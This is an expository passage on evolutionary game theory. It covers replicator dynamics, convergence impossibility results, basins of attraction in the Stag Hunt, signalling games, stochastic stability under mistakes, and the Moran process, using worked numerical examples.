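In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the replicator equation produces cycles that neither grow nor shrink. Rock becomes common, then Paper, then Scissors, then Rock again. The product of the three shares stays constant because its percentage growth rate is the sum of the three payoffs minus three times the average payoff, and both are zero in this game. A population that starts with shares of 50, 25 and 25 per cent has a product of about 0.031, so it stays on the cycle set by those shares and never reaches the equal mixture, where the product is 1/27, or about 0.037.

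The Nash equilibrium still describes the population's average over time. The percentage growth rate of Rock is the share of Scissors minus the share of Paper. Rock ends each cycle with the share it had at the beginning, so Scissors and Paper must have been equally common on average. The same argument applies to the other pairs. Records kept over many years would therefore average one third for each strategy, although the three shares might never have been equal at any one time.

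If the reward for winning is larger than the penalty for losing, the cycles shrink towards the equal mixture. If the penalty is larger, the cycles widen until nearly everyone uses the same strategy for long stretches, then switches rapidly to the next. The outcome also depends on the rule by which agents change strategies. Sandholm's survey shows that in the ordinary game, where the reward and penalty are equal, the Smith and Brown–von Neumann–Nash rules lead to the equal mixture from every starting point, while the replicator equation produces endless cycles.

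Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported a cycle of this kind in 1996 among male side-blotched lizards in California. Males with orange throats defend large territories and can take females from blue-throated males. Yellow-throated males resemble females and sneak matings in the orange males' territories, while blue-throated males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow-throated males away. Each type can therefore spread when another is common. The shares of the three types rose and fell in turn over six years, but that period was too short to show whether the cycles were shrinking.

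Games with more strategies or more roles allow more complicated motion. With two strategies, the population state moves along a line. With three, it moves in a plane, where a path that changes smoothly over time cannot cross itself. In higher dimensions, the motion can be chaotic, so that tiny differences between two starting points grow until the paths no longer resemble each other. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that the replicator equation can produce chaos even in two-player games, and simulations suggesting that chaos is typical of learning in complicated games. A chaotic population's starting point still determines its entire path, but no observer could measure that point accurately enough to make a long-range forecast.

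### The impossibility theorem

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that no rule leads players to a Nash equilibrium in every game, given particular definitions of "rule" and of what it means to reach an equilibrium. The result counts against the informal argument, often made by defenders of equilibrium analysis, that players will reach an equilibrium eventually.

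Their theorem covers every continuous, deterministic rule that takes the players' current mixed strategies to their later ones. The rule can be arbitrarily sophisticated or unrealistic, provided that players who are at a Nash equilibrium stay there. It counts as convergent only if each state has a score between 0 and 1 that varies continuously from state to state. The score must fall whenever the players are not at an equilibrium, and equilibria that are connected to one another must have the same score.

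The proof uses a two-player game with three strategies per player, whose equilibria form a six-sided loop. If a convergent rule existed, the falling score would draw every possible state into a thin tube around this loop. The rule would then continuously deform the whole space of strategies, which has no hole, into a tube that has one. This is topologically impossible, so the game has no convergent rule.

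Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that players can reach an equilibrium from every starting point in every game by following a simple rule, which is to choose an equilibrium in advance and move straight towards it. The theorem therefore does not imply that some players must fail to reach an equilibrium under every rule, although Milionis and colleagues sometimes summarise it that way. In the game with the loop, this simple rule fails the stricter definition because players nudged away from one equilibrium may travel to another, and the score cannot fall between two points where it must be equal.

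A rule that heads straight for a chosen equilibrium satisfies the full definition in "nondegenerate" games, which include almost all games and lack the numerical coincidences that produce such loops. But the rule is a poor model of learning, because the players must find the equilibrium before they take their first step, and computer scientists know of no efficient way to do that in general. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any rule that converges in every game, and whose steps are easy to compute, would imply an efficient method for finding equilibria, which most specialists think does not exist. They proved versions of this for two families of rules, but the general conjecture remains open.

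The difficulty partly remains for approximate equilibria. Milionis and colleagues found a range of games, not just isolated cases, in which no rule converges to the approximate equilibria. This result assumes that players stop as soon as they reach an approximate equilibrium, which is a stronger assumption than stopping at an exact one.

The theorem does not apply to random rules. Players who keep jumping to randomly chosen states will eventually come as close as they like to an equilibrium, although this may take an extremely long time. In a setting closer to ordinary life, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell had already shown that players who know only their own payoffs can fail to reach equilibrium through learning, even in games that have just one.

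Nash's mass-action argument therefore needs separate grounds for its assumption of stable frequencies.

### What the present state leaves out

The replicator equation contains only the current shares and the payoffs. Two populations that play the same game and have the same shares today will therefore have the same future, whatever happened to them before. In the table above, cooperation fell from 90 to 48 per cent over four generations. A newly assembled population playing the same game with 48 per cent cooperators would also have 31 per cent in the next generation.

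In this model, the past affects the future only through the current share of each strategy, including the zero shares of strategies that have died out. These shares can determine which of several equilibria a population approaches, or which cycle it follows in Rock-Paper-Scissors. But once an observer knows the shares exactly, learning how the population reached them does not improve the forecast. The equation treats the payoffs and the list of possible strategies as fixed, although they also have a history.

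An observer who knows a population's exact current state can use the replicator equation to calculate every earlier state. In practice, this soon becomes impossible for a population near a stable equilibrium. For instance, two Hawk-Dove populations that start on opposite sides of the equilibrium soon become too alike for a field biologist to tell apart, and by then their different histories no longer matter for what happens next.

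Whether the current shares of each strategy are enough to determine the next ones is an empirical question. They are not enough if people respond to trends, for instance by adopting a strategy because it has been growing. A modeller can then add last year's shares to the model's current state. Milionis and colleagues treat memory in the same way and expect their impossibility result to extend, under further assumptions, to some players who remember. A modeller can account for almost any influence of the past this way, provided they know which information about the past to include.

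### When the environment changes too

The condition of the environment is one such trace. People may be less inclined to vaccinate their children when a disease is rare, and low vaccination can then lead to an outbreak that makes vaccination attractive again. The payoffs in such cases depend on what the population did earlier.

In *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (2016), Weitz, Eksin and colleagues modelled feedback between players' strategies and their environment by adding a second variable, n, which runs from 0 for a depleted environment to 1 for a rich one. In a rich environment, the players face the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. In a depleted one, the payoffs for cooperating and defecting are swapped, so cooperation is the dominant strategy. Between these extremes, the payoffs are a weighted average of the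 two games. Cooperators restore the environment and defectors degrade it.

If cooperators restore it twice as fast as defectors degrade it, the share of cooperators x and the environment n follow

ε dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − 2n)

dn/dt = n(1 − n)(3x − 1),

where a smaller ε means that strategies change faster relative to the environment. Cooperation spreads when n is below one half and declines when n is above it. The environment improves when more than a third of the population cooperates.

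When half the population cooperates (x = 0.5), cooperation increases if the environmental state n is 0.2 and decreases at the same speed if n is 0.8. An observer who recorded only the strategies would see two identical populations move in opposite directions, and might conclude that history directly influences behaviour. Measuring the environment as well explains the difference, because x and n together determine what happens next.

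The current state of the environment depends on the sum of past good and bad years, but not on their order. Dividing the second equation by n(1 − n) shows that the logarithm of n/(1 − n) changes at the rate 3x − 1, so its value today is its starting value plus the accumulated total of 3x − 1 since then.

From almost any starting point, this population moves in a closed cycle. Cooperators spread in the depleted environment and restore it, defectors then invade and deplete it, and cooperation becomes worthwhile again. An equilibrium analysis at any one moment would usually predict that everyone defects if n is above one half and that everyone cooperates if it is below. Neither prediction would hold for long, because the population changes the game as it moves towards the equilibrium.

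Weitz and colleagues also allowed the strength of the incentives to differ between the rich and depleted environments. Depending on the payoffs, the swings then either grow, with the population spending longer and longer near each extreme, or die away as the population settles at a mixture of cooperators and defectors in a partly restored environment. A larger reward for cooperating among defectors in a depleted environment favours the second outcome. In their model, how fast the environment changes relative to the population's strategies does not determine whether the swings persist. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, a later study, found that this relative speed can be critical when the environment also has dynamics of its own, as a fish stock does when it regrows between harvests.

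## Starting points and which equilibrium a population reaches

The two firms in the effort game had the same payoffs but reached opposite equilibria because they started with different shares of hard workers. Researchers have since run the replicator dynamics in other games from thousands of starting points and counted how many populations reached each equilibrium. The simplest case is the Stag Hunt, the game that Mailath's workplace example is based on.

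### The Stag Hunt

Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or either can go off alone and catch a hare. The payoffs to the row player are:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hare** | 3 | 3 |

As in the effort game, both matching combinations are strict equilibria, and each strategy is evolutionarily stable.

Now suppose that a share x of a large population hunts stag and that partners meet at random. Stag hunters average 4x and hare hunters always get 3, so the two strategies do equally well when x is three quarters. The replicator equation is

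dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3),

which is positive above that threshold and negative below it. With separate generations, a population that starts with 80 per cent stag hunters and one that starts with 70 per cent develop as follows:

| Generation | Stag hunters, starting at 80% | Stag hunters, starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 70% |
| 2 | 82% | 67% |
| 4 | 85% | 60% |
| 6 | 88% | 47% |
| 8 | 91% | 20% |
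| 10 | 94% | under 1% |

The two populations started only ten percentage points apart, but the first is moving toward an average payoff of 4, while the second has almost reached an average of 3.

The basin of attraction of an outcome is the set of starting states from which a population ends there. Here the population ends at stag hunting if the share of stag hunters starts above 75 per cent, and at hare hunting if it starts below. Hare hunting pays less, but its basin is three times as large because it is risk dominant. A hunter who switches alone loses 3 at the hare equilibrium and only 1 at the stag equilibrium, which puts the threshold at 3/(3 + 1). In any two-player, two-strategy coordination game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin.

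The Stag Hunt also shows path dependence, meaning that the final outcome depends on the starting state or the order of events. Suppose a group of hare hunters joins the population that started with 80 per cent stag hunters, and makes up an eighth of the enlarged population. If the group arrives at the beginning, the share of stag hunters falls to 70 per cent and stag hunting dies out. If the same group arrives in generation 10, the share falls from 94 to 82 per cent and then recovers.

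To predict the outcome, an observer only needs to know which side of the threshold a population started on. Populations that start with 76 per cent stag hunters and with 99 per cent both end up hunting stag. In games with more strategies, the boundary between basins is usually too complicated to work out by algebra. Researchers instead draw many starting states at random, normally treating every possible composition of the population as equally likely, and record the share that reaches each outcome. In the Stag Hunt, 25 per cent of starts would lead to stag hunting.

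### Dividing a cake

Two people have to share a cake, and neither has a better claim to it. Each demands a portion without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

Any two demands that add up to the whole cake form a Nash equilibrium. If one person demands 90 per cent, for example, the other's best response is to demand 10. The definition of equilibrium therefore does not single out the equal split that most people would expect.

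In a version of the game with three possible demands, a population can miss the equal split. Modest players demand a third, fair players a half and greedy players two thirds. A modest player always gets a third, a fair player gets a half unless the other player is greedy, and a greedy player gets two thirds only from a modest player. A population of fair players is stable, since a modest newcomer would get a third instead of a half and a greedy one would get nothing. But a population that is half modest and half greedy is also stable. Everyone in it averages a third, while a rare fair player would get a half from modest players and nothing from greedy ones, averaging a quarter. This mixture wastes a third of the cake on average, because two greedy players get nothing and two modest players leave a third unclaimed.

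If the population starts with equal numbers of all three types, modest and fair players both average a third and greedy players average two ninths. As the greedy players decline, the fair players' average rises above the modest players', and the fair players take over. If the population starts with only 10 per cent fair players and 45 per cent of each other type, the fair players average 0.275, less than either of the other types, and die out.

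The philosopher Brian Skyrms simulated cake division in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). About 62 per cent of his starting states led to fair division, and the others led to mixtures of greedier and more modest demands. Fair division evolved almost every time when he added assortment of 0.2, meaning that each player has a fifth of its encounters with its own type and the rest with partners drawn at random.

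The three-demand version shows why this much assortment is enough. When a mixture of greedy and modest players is in equilibrium, both types average a third, so greedy players must meet modest ones in exactly half their encounters. A rare fair player meets modest players just as often, and also meets other fair players in a share e of its encounters, where e is the assortment. It therefore averages ½(½ + e), which exceeds a third when e is greater than one sixth. At e = 0.2, it averages 0.35, so fair players spread and the mixture is no longer stable.

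Unequal conventions arise in laboratory experiments as well as in simulations. In *On the Origin of Convention*, Van Huyck, Battalio and colleagues (1995) had people in symmetrical positions bargain repeatedly, and some groups settled on unequal divisions. The behaviour was roughly what a model of changing population shares would predict.

### Agreeing on a signal

The philosopher David Lewis devised a game in 1969 to explain how a signal can acquire a meaning when nobody has a language in which to agree on one. A sender observes which of several states the world is in and sends one of several signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act. Both players get 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise, so their interests are identical.

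*Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2009) studies the replicator dynamics in a population of senders and a population of receivers. With two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, almost every starting point leads to perfect communication. Senders and receivers always get the same payoff, so the average payoff keeps rising until the populations come to rest, and every resting point without perfect communication is unstable. For example, if the senders ignore the state and the receivers ignore the signal, the receivers choose the right act half the time. A few senders and receivers who share a code still succeed half the time with everyone else but always succeed with each other, so the code spreads.

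The result changes with three states. For example, lookouts might see eagles, leopards and snakes equally often and have three calls, A, B and C. There are six perfect codes, in which each predator has its own call, and these are the game's only evolutionarily stable strategies. Yet when the researchers ran the game from random starting points, about 4.7 per cent of the populations ended up with a partial code. The lookouts might all use A for both eagles and leopards, while some use B for snakes and others use C. Listeners treat B and C as snake calls, but some treat A as an eagle call and others treat it as a leopard call, so they respond correctly two thirds of the time.

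In such a mixed population, lookouts use both B and C for snakes, and one that starts calling B for leopards does worse on average than the residents. It is still right two thirds of the time with listeners who take A to mean an eagle, but only a third of the time with those who take A to mean a leopard, so it dies out before it can meet enough listeners who share its code. Newcomers who used B for leopards would spread if all the lookouts called C for snakes, leaving B idle, and all the listeners took A to mean an eagle. They would then be right two thirds of the time with the residents and always with each other.

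When partners have identical interests, honest signalling evolves about 95 per cent of the time in the three-state game. Some biologists have taken this outcome for granted. Huttegger and Zollman quote William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki, who wrote in 2005 that honest signalling "would be expected" in this case. It evolves much less reliably when some states are more common than others. If one of two states occurs 90 per cent of the time, receivers who ignore the signals and always choose the act for that state are right 90 per cent of the time. Skyrms explains in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* that if senders have no code, a few receivers who start to act on signals will be right only about half the time. This would be as good as ignoring the signals if the states were equally likely, but here it is far worse. Evolution then sometimes leads to no communication, and it does so more often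 the more unequal the states are.

The percentages also depend on the model of change. In simulations of finite populations without mutation, Huttegger and colleagues found partial codes in about 7 per cent of runs with 10,000 senders and 10,000 receivers, and in 14 per cent with 1,000 of each. With 100 of each, only 41 per cent of runs ended in perfect communication. But when they added a small rate of mutation to the replicator dynamics, every simulation reached a nearly perfect code.

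### Honest begging

Signals are harder to explain when the sender has a reason to lie. In 1991, Maynard Smith introduced a simple model of this problem called the Sir Philip Sidney game. In the version that biologists usually discuss, a child is either needy or healthy, and only the child knows which. It can send a costly signal, such as loud begging, or stay silent. The parent then decides whether to give up a resource to the child. Both kinds of child benefit from it, but the needy one benefits more.

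Let a and b be what the needy and the healthy child lose by going without the resource, c the cost of signalling and d the cost to the parent of giving. Parent and child are related to a degree k, and each counts the other's fitness at k times its own. Huttegger and Zollman give the condition under which a child will signal only when needy, if the parent gives only in response to a signal:

a ≥ c + kd ≥ b.

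The middle term is the child's total loss from obtaining the resource, which is the loss from signalling plus its share of the parent's loss. This total must be smaller than the needy child's gain and larger than the healthy child's gain. Suppose a = 0.6, b = 0.2, d = 0.15 and k = 0.5. If the child lost nothing by signalling, the healthy child would lose 0.075 to gain 0.2, so it would beg too, and the parent could not tell the two apart. If the child loses 0.15 by signalling, its total loss is 0.225, so the healthy child stays silent and the needy child still begs.

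The handicap principle, associated with Amotz Zahavi, holds that signals stay honest because they are costly. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* describes the Sidney game as a best case for the principle. When the interests of parent and child partly conflict and signals are costly enough, honest signalling is the only strict equilibrium and the only evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). A biologist who looked only for ESSs would find a single answer and no sign that the population's starting point might matter.

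However, the game also has pooling equilibria, in which the child never signals and the parent either always gives or never gives. Suppose half of all children are needy. With the numbers above, a parent who cannot tell which are needy does better by always giving. No child then has a reason to signal, so this is an equilibrium. It is not strict, because a parent who always gives and a parent who gives only to silent children behave identically when every child is silent.

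Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann pointed out in 1997 that both players can be better off without signalling, as they are in this example. If the parent always gives, average fitness, including relatives' fitness, is 1.425 for the child and 1.35 for the parent, compared with about 1.29 and 1.34 under honest signalling. Honest signalling lets the parent keep the resource when the child is healthy, but here the fitness gained that way is less than the fitness needy children lose by begging.

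Huttegger and Zollman used simulations to find out which equilibrium populations reach. When parent and child had conflicting interests and honest signalling was the only strict equilibrium, populations were more likely to end up without signalling. In some of these cases, fewer than 20 per cent of random starting populations reached the honest equilibrium. Some populations still ended up without signalling when parent and child were clones and so had no conflict of interest. This was especially common if children were nearly always needy or nearly always healthy.

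*Maynard Smith revisited* supports the same conclusion using reinforcement learning, in which agents repeat actions that have brought rewards, instead of replicator dynamics. Over a range of costs and benefits, most agents learned to give and receive the resource without any signal.

Huttegger and Zollman also studied the case where signalling lowers a child's fitness too little to keep every child honest, so that c is less than b − kd. If c is not too small, a hybrid equilibrium appears in which needy children always beg, healthy ones sometimes do, and parents respond to begging only some of the time. Because both sides mix their strategies, this equilibrium is not an ESS either, but populations that start near it stay near it, circling around it. For similar degrees of conflict, it appears to attract significantly more starting populations than fully honest signalling does.

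### Why it is stable and why it evolved

Huttegger and Zollman conclude that biologists have been conflating the question of why a behaviour that looks costly persists with the question of how it evolved. Showing that the behaviour is an ESS answers only the first question, but biologists have often treated it as at least a partial answer to the second because they assumed that evolution can reach any state it can maintain.

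That assumption fails in the Sidney game. The cost of begging explains why healthy children do not start to lie, which is what the handicap principle was designed to explain. But the same model implies that most populations would never have begun to signal honestly. Huttegger and Zollman therefore think the explanation replaces the mystery of why signals stay honest with the mystery of how honest signaling began.

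They also argue, more controversially, that if a model makes a behaviour stable only by making it hard to evolve, it is probably not the right explanation of the stability either. This argument is weaker than the rest of their case, because biologists chose to explain begging because they had observed it, not by picking species at random. If only a fifth of lineages evolved honest signals, there would still be plenty of examples to study. A low figure counts against the handicap explanation mainly if a rival explains the same observations and is easier to reach. The hybrid equilibrium may be such a rival, since more populations reach it and its signals need to reduce fitness only slightly. Field biologists could compare the two by measuring how much begging reduces fitness and how often healthy young beg.

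Maynard Smith had already accepted that biologists must study how populations change when a game has several ESSs, but the Sidney game with conflicting interests has only one. The other outcomes a population can reach are equilibria that fail the ESS test. Huttegger and Zollman expect such equilibria to be common in games where one player moves after seeing what another has done. In these games, two strategies often differ only in how they respond to a move that nobody makes. Both strategies earn the same payoff, so the equilibrium is not strict, and a population can drift between them while staying in equilibrium.

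Huttegger and Zollman consider equilibrium analysis an indispensable first step and recommend using it alongside explicit models of change. They acknowledge that their own results rely on the replicator dynamics, and that finite or spatially structured populations might behave differently.

### Whether every start is equally likely

A defender of equilibrium analysis can object to all of these percentages. The simulations treat every starting composition of the population as equally likely, but no biological process distributes populations that way. If real populations always started from the few compositions that lead to honest signalling, the 20 per cent figure would be irrelevant.

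The figures even depend on how the modeller lists the strategies. In the Stag Hunt, 25 per cent of starting states lead to stag hunting. If the modeller divides hare hunters into morning and afternoon hunters with the same payoffs, the threshold is still 75 per cent stag hunters. But if every combination of the three shares is equally likely, the chance of starting above that threshold is only one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent.

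The probability that a population reaches an equilibrium therefore depends on how likely it is to start in each part of the space, as well as on the size of the equilibrium's basin. Inferring that a population evolved to an ESS because the ESS is stable ignores starting points. That inference would be valid only if every plausible starting point led to the ESS, which a researcher would have to show.

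A more realistic assumption about where signalling populations start probably makes the problem worse. A species that begs today presumably had ancestors that did not, and Huttegger and Zollman consider the question of origin most pressing in such cases. Those ancestors would have started near a pooling equilibrium, and almost all populations that start near one end up at some pooling equilibrium. The honest equilibrium might therefore be harder to reach than the figure of 20 per cent suggests.

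Real ancestors could also have started from a more favourable point. For example, hungry chicks may have made more noise than well-fed ones before any parent responded to it, which would have given parents a cue to use. That is a hypothesis about a particular species' past, and a biologist would need evidence from that species or its relatives to support it.

Basin sizes still indicate how much a researcher needs to know about a population's starting point to predict where it ends up. In the Lewis game with two equally likely states, almost every start leads to perfect communication, so any reasonable assumption about the ancestors gives the same prediction. The same is true of cake division with an assortment of 0.2. In the Stag Hunt or in cake division without assortment, each outcome has a large basin, so a researcher who knows nothing about the start can't make a confident prediction.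 If an equilibrium has a very small basin, a population probably needed an unusual start to reach it, or a later disturbance large enough to move it into that basin. Random mutation can sometimes provide such a disturbance.

### A test with people

Biologists can rarely observe where a population started, but experimenters can. In *Adaptive behavior and coordination failure*, Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1997) designed a game to test whether groups of people who started on opposite sides of the boundary between two basins of attraction would move to different equilibria.

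In groups of seven, people each chose a number from 1 to 14, anonymously and simultaneously. The experimenters then announced the median, which is the middle choice when the seven are ranked, and the group played again, for 15 rounds in total. Everyone had a table showing how their earnings depended on their own choice and the median. In general, people earned the most by choosing a low number when the median was low and a high number when it was high.

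The game had one equilibrium in which everyone chose 3 and earned 60 cents a round, and another in which everyone chose 12 and earned $1.12. The boundary between the starting points that led to each lay between medians of 7 and 8. If a player expected a median of 7, the best choice was 5, which paid 83 cents. If everyone reasoned that way, the median would fall to 5, and the best replies would then fall to 4 and 3. If a player instead expected a median of 8, the best choice was 10, and the best replies then rose to 11 and 12. A group that began at 7 should therefore have moved toward 3, and a group that began at 8 should have moved toward 12.

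The economist Vincent Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, summarises the results from ten groups. The five groups with a first median of 7 or below all converged almost perfectly on 3, and the five with a first median of 8 or above all converged almost perfectly on 12. If each group had been equally likely to reach either equilibrium regardless of its first median, all ten would fit this pattern about once in a thousand experiments.

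Players in the low groups could see from the table that choosing 12 together would pay nearly twice as much, but no player could move the group there alone. A player who chose 12 when the median was 3 would lose a dollar. Van Huyck and colleagues described these cases as coordination failures that grew from "small historical accidents".

The experiment is good evidence that basins of attraction can predict what people do. It is less informative about starting points outside the laboratory, because the experimenters designed the payoffs to put the boundary near the middle of the range, where groups were likely to start on both sides of it. With the boundary at 3, nearly all the groups might have reached the high equilibrium, and an analyst could have predicted that without seeing the first-round choices.

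Crawford concludes that, in general, even if we know people will eventually learn to play some equilibrium, we can't predict which one without knowing how their first choices are distributed. He notes that people without relevant experience have to think through what others might do, whereas people with experience mostly expect others to behave as they did before. The payoff table and a simple learning rule explain how the groups moved after the first round, but not why one group's first median was 7 and another's was 8. That difference depended on the expectations the players brought with them.

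## Mutation, chance and the long run

In the median experiment, the groups that settled on 3 would have earned nearly twice as much at 12, but they played only 15 rounds. Over a longer period, people experiment, misjudge the situation, or are replaced by newcomers who don't know the custom. Enough of these deviations at once could move a group from one basin of attraction to another. If a population keeps moving back and forth, its starting point may eventually stop mattering.

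### Counting mistakes

Dean Foster and Peyton Young brought this idea into evolutionary game theory in 1990. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) applied it to games with two strategies, and Young published a closely related model the same year. In a simple version, everyone in a finite population chooses a strategy in each round. Each player chooses the best reply to what the others did in the previous round with probability 1 − ε, and mistakenly chooses the other strategy with probability ε.

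If ε is zero, a population that reaches a strict equilibrium stays there forever. If ε is positive, the population can get from any state to any other, and the share of time it spends in each state approaches a value that does not depend on where it started. A state is stochastically stable if this share does not shrink to zero as ε does. If only one state is stochastically stable, the population spends nearly all its time there in the long run, provided mistakes are rare enough.

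An analyst finds that state by counting how many mistakes it takes to leave each equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag is the better choice only if about three quarters of the population does it. In a population of 20 that all hunt hare, about 15 must hunt stag by mistake in the same round before the others have a reason to switch. If all 20 hunt stag, about 5 mistakes are enough to make hare the better choice. The probability that 15 particular players make mistakes together is ε¹⁵, compared with ε⁵ for 5 players. At a mistake rate of 10 per cent, the second probability is ten billion times the first, and the ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks. Everyone hunting hare is therefore the only stochastically stable state, even for a population that began by hunting stag.

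The same reasoning applies to any two-strategy coordination game in which everyone meets everyone else. The population leaves the risk-dominant equilibrium only if more than half its members make mistakes, but can reach it if fewer than half do. In the effort game, low effort is more likely in the long run, although both workers would earn more from high effort. Mailath regards stochastic stability as an important new principle because it can distinguish between strict equilibria, which some of the most influential older criteria can't.

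### How long the long run is

If leaving an equilibrium takes m simultaneous mistakes, the average wait grows in proportion to (1/ε)ᵐ as the mistake rate ε falls. At a mistake rate of 10 per cent, this gives 10⁵ for leaving the stag equilibrium, which takes 5 mistakes, and 10¹⁵ for leaving the hare equilibrium, which takes 15. These figures overestimate the actual wait because they ignore how many different groups of players could make the mistakes. There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 players out of 20, and just as many ways to choose 15.

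The full calculation, which counts a population exactly at the threshold as having crossed it, gives an average wait of about 23 rounds to leave the stag equilibrium and about 100 billion to leave the hare equilibrium. If the hunters go out once a day, these waits are about three weeks and nearly 300 million years. A small, error-prone group that starts out hunting stag therefore soon behaves like one that always hunted hare.

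Groups that are larger or make fewer mistakes stay where they started for much longer. The table gives the average number of rounds before a population of stag hunters switches to hunting hare.

| Hunters | Mistakes required | Rounds at a 10% mistake rate | Rounds at a 1% mistake rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 23 | 730,000 |
| 100 | 25 | 76,000 | about 10²⁷ |
| 200 | 50 | 1.1 billion | about 10⁵³ |

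With 200 hunters and a 10 per cent mistake rate, the hunters would eventually switch to hare, but the expected wait is about three million years of daily hunting.

Kandori and his co-authors recognised this difficulty. Weidenholzer's *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (2010) repeats their example of the QWERTY keyboard. Even if another layout were better, so many people use QWERTY that people switching independently would be very unlikely to displace it within any reasonable time.

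Sandholm describes a theorem that explains why models without chance work well for large populations. Over any fixed period, a large enough population almost certainly stays close to the path that the deterministic equation predicts, because individual accidents average out. The population's starting point therefore matters throughout that period. Sandholm concludes that, unless the time horizon is very long, modellers would often do better with predictions that depend on history. If the population keeps growing, or people make fewer mistakes as they gain experience, the starting point may always matter.

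### Learning from neighbours

These long waits arise in models where everyone responds to the whole population. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that history largely determines play in large populations of this kind, but that chance and learning can plausibly determine it when people interact only with a few neighbours.

Suppose the hunters live around a circle, and each hunts only with the two neighbours on either side. A stag hunter with one stag-hunting neighbour and one hare-hunting neighbour averages 2, and would get 3 by hunting hare. If two adjacent hunters switch to hare by mistake, each now has a hare-hunting neighbour, so both do better by continuing to hunt hare. The stag hunters on either side of them then switch too, and hare hunting spreads around the circle by two hunters per round.

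In a circle of 200 hunters with a mistake rate of 1 per cent, two neighbours hunt hare by mistake in the same round about once every 50 rounds. Hare hunting then spreads to everyone within about 100 more rounds, if no further mistakes interfere. When everyone meets everyone, the switch to hare hunting takes about 10⁵³ rounds. By contrast, leaving the hare equilibrium on the circle takes at least 100 mistakes.

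The wait depends on the size of the neighbourhood rather than the population. If each person responds to k neighbours on each side, the wait grows in proportion to (1/ε)ᵏ. The past could therefore stop influencing a custom much sooner if people follow it mainly with family and colleagues than if it depends on what a whole country does.

A population also changes much faster through a series of small steps between intermediate resting states than through one large jump, as Ellison (2000) showed in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution*. Weidenholzer retells Ellison's example of a mouse that needs two mutations to become a bat. If a mouse with only the first mutation, a flap of skin, can survive, the second can come many generations later; otherwise both must happen together.

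### Where mistakes come from

The counting argument assumes that mistakes are equally likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, objected that its conclusion depends mostly on this assumption. Economists usually interpret mistakes as experiments, and people who are doing well have less reason to experiment. Hunters in the stag equilibrium already get the highest payoff in the game, while those in the hare equilibrium might try stag in the hope that others will join them.

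Suppose hare hunters make mistakes with probability ε and stag hunters with probability ε⁴. Leaving the stag equilibrium still takes 5 mistakes, but the probability that 5 particular players make them together is now ε²⁰. This is smaller than the ε¹⁵ for leaving the hare equilibrium, so the long run favours stag. Any exponent above 3 reverses the prediction. A constant ratio between the two rates would not reverse it, even if stag hunters made a tenth as many mistakes, because the number of mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium still decides the outcome as ε approaches zero.

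An exponent above 3 is a strong assumption, because it means that stag hunters err less than once in a thousand choices when hare hunters err once in ten. But other games need a smaller difference. In Weidenholzer's example of 101 players, it takes 40 mistakes to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium and 60 to leave it. If players in the other equilibrium err with probability ε² instead of ε, reaching the risk-dominant equilibrium becomes as unlikely as 80 ordinary mistakes, and the prediction reverses.

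Bergin and Lipman proved a general version of this result. By choosing small mistake rates that vary from state to state, an analyst can keep the population as close as they like to any long-run pattern that is possible without mistakes, such as staying at one particular equilibrium. An analyst who wants to use random mistakes to choose between equilibria therefore needs a theory of why people make them.

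Different theories favor different outcomes in the Stag Hunt. If dissatisfaction leads people to experiment, stag hunting may last longer than the simple count of mistakes suggests. If people avoid mistakes that would greatly reduce their payoff, the case for hare becomes stronger, because a stag hunter who makes a lone mistake loses only 1, while a hare hunter loses 3. Sandholm describes models of this second kind, in which the analyst must consider both how many mistakes it takes to leave an equilibrium and how unlikely each one is.

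The outcome also depends on how people learn. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed that the payoff-dominant equilibrium prevails if people copy whatever did best in the latest round of random pairings. For example, if two hare hunters try stag and happen to meet, both get 4, and everyone else copies them. Two mistakes and a lucky pairing are therefore enough to move a population of any size out of the hare equilibrium. By contrast, leaving the stag equilibrium takes mistakes by more than a fifth of the population.

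Weidenholzer reports, from work by Chongmin Kim and Kam-Chau Wong, that adding an option nobody has a reason to choose can also reverse the prediction. Suppose the new option badly hurts everyone who meets a player using it, but hurts those playing the risk-dominant strategy most. If the harm is large enough, one person choosing it by mistake gives everyone else a reason to abandon the risk-dominant strategy. A single mistake can then cause a shift that previously required mistakes by more than half the population.

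Local interaction weakens these objections. On a large circle, a few neighbouring mistakes can start the spread of the risk-dominant strategy, while the number of mistakes needed to undo it grows with the population. In Weidenholzer's examples, a large enough population therefore still reaches the risk-dominant equilibrium, even with unequal mistake rates or an added dominated strategy.

### Takeover by chance

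Biologists usually model chance through births and deaths instead of mistaken choices. The standard model is the Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran devised in 1958. It describes a population of fixed size. At each step, one member is chosen to reproduce, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member, which dies. Without further mutation, one type eventually takes over the population.

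In a population of N, a neutral mutant, which has the same fitness as everyone else, takes over with probability 1/N. This is because the whole population will eventually descend from one of its present members, and each member is equally likely to be that ancestor. In a population of 20, the probability is 5 per cent. A mutant with a constant fitness advantage of 10 per cent takes over such a population about 11 per cent of the time, so it usually disappears despite its advantage.

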